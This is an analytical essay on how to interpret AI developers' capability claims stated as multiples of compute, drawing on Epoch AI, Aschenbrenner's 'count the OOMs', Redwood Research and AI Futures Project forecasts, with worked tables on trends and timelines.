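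At the launch, Musk called Grok-3 an order of magnitude more capable than Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025). This is a different claim that uses the same number. The benchmarks xAI showed could support the claim that Grok-3 was better than Grok-2, and even better than GPT-4o, but not that it was ten times better than Grok-2.

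In September 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Altman said the company had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. It isn't clear whether he meant Astra, its successors or both. International Business Times reports Astra's GPU count alongside Greg Brockman's phrase "generational leap", but gives no multiple.

On the ECI, Astra was a large step up from GPT-5, but about as large as the earlier trend predicted. Using data from before Astra's release, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Adding 13 months at that rate to GPT-5's score of 150 gives about 165, and Astra scored 167. That 2-point difference is less than two months of progress, and it is smaller than Epoch AI's 90% intervals for earlier models, which are 3 to 5 points wide.

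Altman may have known more than this. OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling unusually fast since early 2026, which outsiders didn't learn until November. But he had also promised GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4, and outsiders couldn't tell whether his "much, much, much" was informed or an ordinary sales pitch.

He made a more useful prediction at a preview for selected customers, where he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". The prediction has no number, but people could at least look for the inventions. The mathematical results that OpenAI has since described may well come from a later model than the first version of Astra.

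### How to read the next claim

1. Name the quantity. If the speaker gives no unit, treat the claim as a ranking ("better than the last one") and don't calculate with it.
2. Find the reference model. It may be the previous release, the previous whole version number or a competitor.
3. Find the test conditions, such as the version of the test, the number of attempts, the tools and how long the model could think.
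4. Ask who measured it, and whether a second figure is really independent of the first.
5. Convert to another quantity only with a range.
6. Compare the result with what the trend would have given over the same period.

Musk's compute claim is a good one to practise on. It compares Grok-3's pretraining compute with Grok-2's, and the multiple depends heavily on that choice of reference. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 used 15 times the compute of Grok-2 and 22 times that of GPT-4, but only 1.7 times that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month. A compute figure has no test conditions in the usual sense, but a forecaster should check whether it includes post-training.

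xAI supplied the number, and also much of the basis for Epoch AI's estimate. In its analysis of Grok 4's training, Epoch AI describes xAI's statements as "often vague". If xAI had exaggerated the length of the run, for instance, both multiples could be too high.

Judging by the three families of Meta models in the Rosetta Stone paper, ten times the compute adds between 6 and 11 index points, or roughly a quarter to almost half of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better methods would add to that gain. So "10X more compute" was compatible with a clearly better chatbot, but it didn't support "ten times as capable".

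Finally, a forecaster can compare the jump with the trend. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, or about 2.2-fold in the roughly six months between Grok-2 and Grok-3, so a tenfold jump was far above trend. In February 2025, a forecaster could have learned that xAI had caught up with the largest training runs in the industry and that the company couldn't keep multiplying its compute by ten every six months. Grok 4 came five months later with about 1.1 times Grok-3's compute.

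### How long does a hundredfold increase take?

Suppose a developer says that its next model will have 100 times the effective compute of the current one. How long that takes depends on the yearly growth in training compute and in the savings from better methods:

years = ln(100) / ln(growth in compute × growth from methods)

The table combines Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute with three rates of improvement in methods. The last column shows how many points the ECI frontier would gain in the same time at 14 points a year.

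| Methods improve by | Effective compute grows by | Time for a factor of 100 | ECI points in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 15 times a year | 1.7 years | 24 |
| 6 times a year | 30 times a year | 1.4 years | 19 |
| 16 times a year | 80 times a year | 1.1 years | 15 |

The first rate is the usual estimate for pretraining. The second is slightly above the top of that estimate's 95% interval, and the third is the median estimate of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given test score has fallen. Uncertainty about hardware matters less, since compute growth of 4 or 6 times a year instead of 5 would change the first row to 1.9 or 1.6 years.

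The growth rates in the first and third rows are nearly interchangeable for forecasting dates, but not for forecasting multiples. Effective compute grows by a factor of 100 in 1.7 years at the first rate and in 1.1 years at the third. After 1.7 years, though, the third rate gives a factor of about 1,700.

OpenAI Japan's slide fits the first row oddly well. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and 1.7 years later is late 2024. Nagasaki may have been showing a projection of effective compute, but that is a guess. If he was, OpenAI's base models didn't follow the projection, because o1's pretraining loss is almost the same as GPT-4's.

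The 16-fold rate is wrong for a flagship model because it describes developers catching up to a score that another has already reached. If a leading developer reaches a new score with 10²⁶ FLOP, a smaller company might reach the same score a year later with a sixteenth as much. Methods across the field may have improved only threefold in that time. The remaining factor of about five could come from advantages that followers have, such as being able to train on the leader's outputs. The leader has no such help with its next model, and methods that worked in small experiments may do less well in a run larger than any before.

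The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting when a developer with a hundredth of the compute will match today's best model. That takes 1.7 years if the rate is 16-fold a year, and 4.2 years if it is 3-fold. This rate matters more than the pace of new flagship models for judging how soon a dangerous ability will spread.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in these units in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He proposed to "count the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He estimated that effective compute had risen by 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and thought this had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore a similar jump in ability.

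His trend lines had compute and methods each adding half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of 3.2), which makes 4 orders of magnitude over four years. His best guess was 5, which seems to need the larger of the two clusters he discussed. He called that cluster, which would cost over $100 billion, plausible, and the smaller one very likely.

The table compares the compute half of this with what followed, starting from GPT-4's release date and its estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

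| Model | Aschenbrenner's trend, relative to GPT-4 | Estimated compute, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 10 times | 3 or 13 times |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 9 times | 22 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 15 times | 24 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55 times | 29–62 times, if the reported duration is right |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 25–79 times | Under 5 times |

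The trend has held up well for the largest training runs. But it would not have helped a forecaster pick the best model, because Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models far below the trend line.

The forecast did worse for base models, which were the subject of Aschenbrenner's main graph. On his trend, the effective compute of OpenAI's base models should have grown several hundredfold between GPT-4 and late 2025, but their loss had barely moved by GPT-5.2. OpenAI made up some of the shortfall in 2026, when the loss of its base models began to fall quickly.

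Capabilities improved anyway, through a third category that Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". He meant changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it write out its reasoning, giving it tools and letting it work for longer. He cited METR's evaluations, in which success on a set of tasks rose from 5% for GPT-4's base model to 20% after post-training, and to nearly 40% with further post-training, tools and surrounding software.

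He also predicted the next such change fairly precisely. He wrote that models could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their errors over much longer chains of reasoning. He suggested that using 10,000 times as many tokens might improve models as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. He based this estimate on experiments with the board game Hex, so it was little more than an analogy. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

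Aschenbrenner was broadly right to expect fast improvement. But he admitted that unhobbling was hard to put on the same scale as compute and methods, and unhobbling then accounted for most of OpenAI's progress for more than a year. This is a serious problem for his approach, because a forecaster who counted only compute and methods would have expected the improvement in base models and missed the reasoning models.

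His central claim was that it was "strikingly plausible" for models to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that deadline hasn't passed.

### What ten times the effective compute buys

Suppose we accept a multiple of effective compute. What would a user notice? Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes one of the few attempts at an answer. It suggests that an AI developer could turn each tenfold increase into all of the following at once:

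- three times as many copies of the model running in parallel
- 1.25 times the speed
- a gain in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations among human professionals.

An alternative version uses rank instead of standard deviations. Each tenfold increase then improves the model's rank 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th. Redwood Research thinks this version may fit better around the level of the best humans but predicts too little progress beyond that level.

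Under the first version, the hundredfold increase from the worked example would give nine times as many copies, each about 1.6 times as fast and 2.4 standard deviations better. A model at the level of the median professional would move to about the 99th percentile. That is a big improvement, but "100 times better" is not a natural way to describe it.

The figure of 1.2 comes partly from exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law-school admission test and 1.9 on AP calculus, and two other results fell in between. The average over the five exams is 1.2. Redwood Research assumes that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. Using single exams instead of the average would widen the range to 0.3 to 1.9.

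Other evidence gives higher values. A comparison of human brain size with IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Redwood Research gives these values less weight and describes the whole analysis as speculative with "huge error bars". The estimate is also meant for AI systems that already match top human experts, so applying it to an ordinary chatbot, as I did for the median professional, is even more speculative.

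### Three anchors for one milestone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses effective compute as an intermediate step in forecasting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028.

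AI Futures Project's model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. At first, the group based this estimate on METR's time horizons alone. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how quickly horizons will grow. In August 2026, the group added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

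Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

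The answer is sensitive to the starting values:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |

Each starting value has some support. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. An earlier survey found 1.25, but it covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the later one used a geometric mean, so the increase from 1.25 to 4 is hard to interpret.

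The revenue anchor is based on the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 17% per point. AI Futures Project notes that this omits other causes of growth, such as profit margins and the share of its computers that a company uses to serve customers. It expects revenue growth to slow.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which surprised the group and made it somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

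AI Futures Project has also switched the default unit on its website from effective compute to the ECI, for two reasons. First, effective compute can be defined only relative to some measure of capability, since "the same performance" has to mean the same score on something. Second, the group increasingly doubts that a single amount of training compute determines what a model can do.

Its forecasts now assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. But Altman told Axios that he expected progress on safety to set the pace from then on. If he is right, a forecast of what developers could build may be accurate and still give the wrong release date.

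### Multiples or tasks?

One reason to count multiples of compute or power is that these inputs grow smoothly and have a long record. A forecaster can also see a data centre under construction before anyone has trained a model in it. Test scores are more erratic. Situational Awareness recounts that in 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. In June 2022 the score was about 50%, above the top of the range that professional forecasters had predicted.

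Compute is also the right unit when the question is about compute. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A regulator enforcing a law that uses that threshold needs such a forecast, regardless of what the models can do.

Forecasters can avoid the conversions by forecasting tasks directly. Two people can agree that effective compute will grow a hundredfold and still disagree about whether the resulting model could run a payroll department. If they forecast whether it could, they have to argue about what matters, and they can later find out who was right.

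Even a well-measured improvement on one task can mislead about another. A reader of the August update objected that a speedup for human programmers doesn't show that AI could work without them. If AI multiplies what a person produces, it may produce nothing without that person. An uplift of 20 could therefore be weak evidence that a company would fire its engineers.

It is probably best to use both, for different jobs. Multiples are good for estimating roughly when a model two or three steps better will exist, and for noticing when a developer departs from the trend. To predict what that model will do, it is better to name a task, a success rate and a date. The AI Futures Project did something similar in *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025. By its own grading, events have moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, while some specific predictions, such as the Chinese government consolidating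 the country's AI projects, seem not to have come true.

Whether people use a better model is a further question. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared benchmark gains with the behaviour of its business customers. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. These are valid multiples of requests, but they don't measure usefulness.

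The researchers then grouped the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, by department, such as engineering or marketing. For each of 19 departments, they compared GPT-5.6's improvement over GPT-5.5 with the growth in the department's share of requests to frontier models. The correlation was 0.34. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out other influences on it.

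That reading is generous, because a correlation of 0.34 means that differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With only 19 departments, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are also consistent with no relationship.
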